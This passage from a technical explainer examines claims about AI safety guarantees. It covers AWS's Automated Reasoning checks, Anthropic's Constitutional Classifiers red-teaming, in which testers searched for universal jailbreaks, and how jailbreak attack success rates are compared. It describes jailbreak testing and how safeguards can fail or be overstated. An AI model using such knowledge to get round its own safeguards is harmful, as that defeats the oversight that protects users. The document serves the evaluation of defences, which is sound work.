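The third step often turns up a term that overstates the result. A "near access-free" model can still reproduce its training data word for word, although the name suggests it can't copy. A "domain certificate" from VALID covers only the off-topic texts in a test sample. *Beyond Red-Teaming* called a classifier's coverage "perfect" when it was 100% only after rounding. Cullen and colleagues object to the word "guarantee" itself.

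### Valid and invalid conversions

The *union bound* turns a limit on one answer into a limit on many. If each of n answers is unsafe with probability at most p, the probability that any of them is unsafe is at most n · p, even if the answers aren't independent. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a year of the health chatbot's answers, n · p is about 315, which is useless as a limit on a probability because no probability exceeds 1. But n · p also limits the expected number of unsafe answers, so a certificate of 10⁻⁶ per answer allows an average of up to about 315 a year. The limit on each answer has to hold for the twentieth answer in a conversation as well as the first, which a test of single questions doesn't establish.

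A limit that holds for every prompt also holds for any average over prompts. The reverse is not valid, because an average says nothing about the worst prompt. It does limit how common bad prompts can be:

share of requests with a risk above t ≤ average risk / t

If the average risk is 10⁻⁶, at most one request in 1,000 can have a risk above 10⁻³. At 864,000 requests a day, that still allows up to 864 such requests daily.

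If no prompt becomes more than c times as common in new traffic, the average risk grows by at most a factor of c. For example, if questions about flu become three times as common in winter, an average risk of 10⁻⁶ rises to at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. No such c exists if an attacker sends prompts that ordinary users never send.

Failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. If every attempt fails, testers can calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the success rate only if they drew their attempts at random from a fixed population, and the limit applies only to that population. But people trying to break a system choose each attempt based on earlier ones, and the next person may try something new. A single success is enough to prove that an attack exists.

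### Amazon's logic-based checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a feature that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. The advertised claim has changed over time. AWS's preview notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), offered "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. The general release notice, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), replaced this with the figure in its title. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses", with "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". AWS does not explain on either of the last two pages how it measured the 99%.

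*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at AWS, provides the closest published count and describes how the check works. Language models first translate the policy document into logical rules, which experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.

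In one example, a park charges $50 for entry, with 25% off in the low season, a further 40% off for seniors and a $10 fee for processing the senior discount. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to get in during the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. Entry with the full senior discount costs $35.75 including tax, but visitors can also buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using the credit reduces the senior discount to 25% but lowers the total to $35.34. The solver found this cheaper option, while two Claude models that judged the chatbot's answer without a solver approved it.

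When the solver returns "valid", it has proved that the conclusion follows from the rules and premises as the language models translated them. Only testing can show how often those translations are right. An and colleagues ran the check three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand.

| | Correct answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
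| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

The paper defines *soundness* as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, which gives 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. It follows from the same four numbers that 5.6% of the approvals were wrong, that the check approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and that it made the right decision 42.4% of the time. Most readers would probably take "accuracy in detecting correct responses" to mean either the 14.9% or the 42.4%.

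A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An earlier method, LINC, scored 99.9% in the same test by approving only 76 of the 1,689 answers. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the soundness score, and report the other figures next to it. They chose soundness because their customers wanted to know how often a request would end in a wrong approval. A company can send unapproved answers back for revision or to its staff, so a low approval rate may be acceptable. But if the health chatbot's traffic resembled this test, in which a third of the answers were bad, the check would still wrongly approve about 5,100 answers a day.

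Repeated revision may also lower soundness below 99.4%. In another experiment, a language model used the check's feedback to revise unapproved answers up to ten times. Soundness was then 89.9% and 93.9%, as measured with two other automated judges. Those judges also make mistakes, but some decline should be expected because each revision is another chance for the check to approve a wrong answer.

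Correcting the rules by hand seems to help. For one airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none in 62 test cases. Only about a third of those cases were held out from the corrections.

AWS is more precise in its documentation than in its announcements. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. If no variable records whether a doctor's note is genuine, a student's claim to a late deadline might pass with a fake one. A dosing policy with no variable for blood thinners could approve ibuprofen for someone on warfarin. The checks don't protect against manipulated input, and they only report a verdict, so the operator's own software has to do any blocking.

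Restated, the claim is that an approved answer follows from the policy if the language models translated both the answer and the policy correctly. In a test with uncorrected policies, about one approval in 18 was wrong. "Mathematical guarantees" accurately describes the solver but not the whole system.

### Anthropic's red-teaming results

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses guardrail classifiers called Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests them by red-teaming, which means inviting people to try to break them. Their main goal is to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" for the company's 2026 system.

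*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the count behind this claim. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. Language models score the answers against a list of key facts for each question. No attack succeeded on all eight questions. The headline claim would therefore be true even if an attack had obtained full answers to seven.

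The history of the first version shows why the word "yet" matters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then put a version that needed less compute and refused fewer harmless requests online for a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had not changed the classifiers during the week, so that jailbreak would have worked on the first day too.

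Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate system before the final one. Participants in the paid programme made 569,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic did not claim that no jailbreak exists. In 2025 it warned that its classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, and when it announced the 2026 system it acknowledged that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. It argues, reasonably, that its tests were in one way easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions.

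The evidence shows only that testers found one attack that got substantially detailed answers to six or seven of eight weapons questions, and none that got such answers to all eight. It doesn't set an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success. It also doesn't cover wrong doses, which these classifiers don't check for.

### Comparing systems by attack success rate

The security vendor NeuralTrust writes in *Are constitutional classifiers a reliable safety layer for enterprise Claude deployments?* (updated October 2026) that the new classifiers reduce jailbreak success "from 86% to 0.005 per thousand queries". Taken literally, this is a 172,000-fold reduction.

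Both numbers come from Anthropic, but they measure different things. The 86% is the share of 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers. The 0.005 is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that people found in the 2026 system per thousand attempts, and an attack that exploits one of them may work nearly every time. Anthropic compares the 86% with 4.4%, the success rate of the same kind of prompts on the same model with the first classifiers, and that comparison is valid for those prompts. NeuralTrust's article does warn that two kinds of attack still get through.

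*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when attack success rates can be compared. An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. Two rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate the same quantity.

One common difference is the number of tries. A published study reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack, GCG. The new attack generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, whereas GCG got a single answer. If a request has probability p of drawing a harmful answer, K independent tries succeed at least once with probability

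1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a weakness shows up in one answer out of a hundred (p = 0.01), the chance that it appears at least once in K = 392 independent answers is 98%, so it is almost certain to count as a success.

The formula works for a single request but not for a success rate averaged over requests. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, almost all of them will succeed at least once in 49 tries. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the rate stays at 20% however many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this difference. With most sampling settings, the one-try rate for Llama 2 stayed near 20%, but the 49-try rate rose with temperature because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

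They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, with no attack, and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. In a large comparison of 17 attacks, the best scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. A new attack that gets many tries should therefore have to do better than sending the plain request repeatedly.

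Fiedler found that a judge's errors can differ from one model to another. This can make two equally safe systems look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each system's answers are harmful, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, for a measured harmful rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for a measured rate of 60%. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error for each system.

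Some test requests aren't harmful. One widely used set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it counts as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in the set's political activities category clearly violated OpenAI's policy. They still consider red-teaming valuable for finding examples of failure, which doesn't require comparable failure rates.

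Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems more carefully. They use the same threshold for a high-risk vulnerability throughout and divide by the number of attempts.

| System | Model it protects | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
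| Two-stage classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final 2026 system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The paper describes the final system as the most robust of the four. That may be true, but the test conditions changed. Before the third test, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards for more universal attacks. The success counts are also small. Even if the attempts were independent trials, one success in 198,000 would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.028 per thousand (95% Clopper-Pearson interval), which is above the measured rate of the oldest system. The evidence for lower computational overhead is much clearer, since the final system adds only 3.5% as much computation as the oldest.

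### Choosing a framing

An operator choosing a guarantee can start with the harm they want to prevent, listed in the last column, and then check whether the trust it requires is realistic.

| Framing | What the operator must trust | Prompts covered | Main cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on outputs, with sampling | The judge; traffic and model stay the same | One prompt, or an average over a population | About 1.7 billion clean samples for the yearly target | Fairly common harms that experts can label |
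| Label on outputs, with tree search | The judge; the reported token probabilities | One prompt | Few model runs for short answers, far too many for long ones | Leaks of short texts; proving that a model can fail |
| Filter that covers every small edit | The filter's detection of unedited harmful prompts | Harmful prompts with up to d added tokens | d + 1 filter runs for text added at the end, many more for scattered text | Known harmful requests in disguise |
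| Region in embedding space | Dangerous texts land in the region | Any whose embedding lands in the region | Very little for a linear classifier | An extra check after ordinary testing |
| Score enforced during generation | The formula for the score; the numerical approximation | All | About a third more computing time in the robot test | Physical limits, such as smooth movement |
| Limit by a reference model | The reference model almost never writes unsafe text | All | A second model; rejected good answers | Copying; a finite list of forbidden texts |
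| Consensus sampling | Enough of the models are safe on the prompt | All | Several models and drafts; abstentions | Hidden messages or flaws planted in one model |
| Exact check with rejection | The written rule | All | Extra drafts, especially if the model rarely follows the rule | Required sentences, such as a fixed warning |
| Rule on traces | The record of actions, its translation and the rule | All | Writing the rules; slower tasks | Payments, data access and other tool use |
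| World model with a specification | The world model and the definition of harm | All situations that the model includes | Building and checking the model | Small, well-understood systems, such as a table of dose limits |
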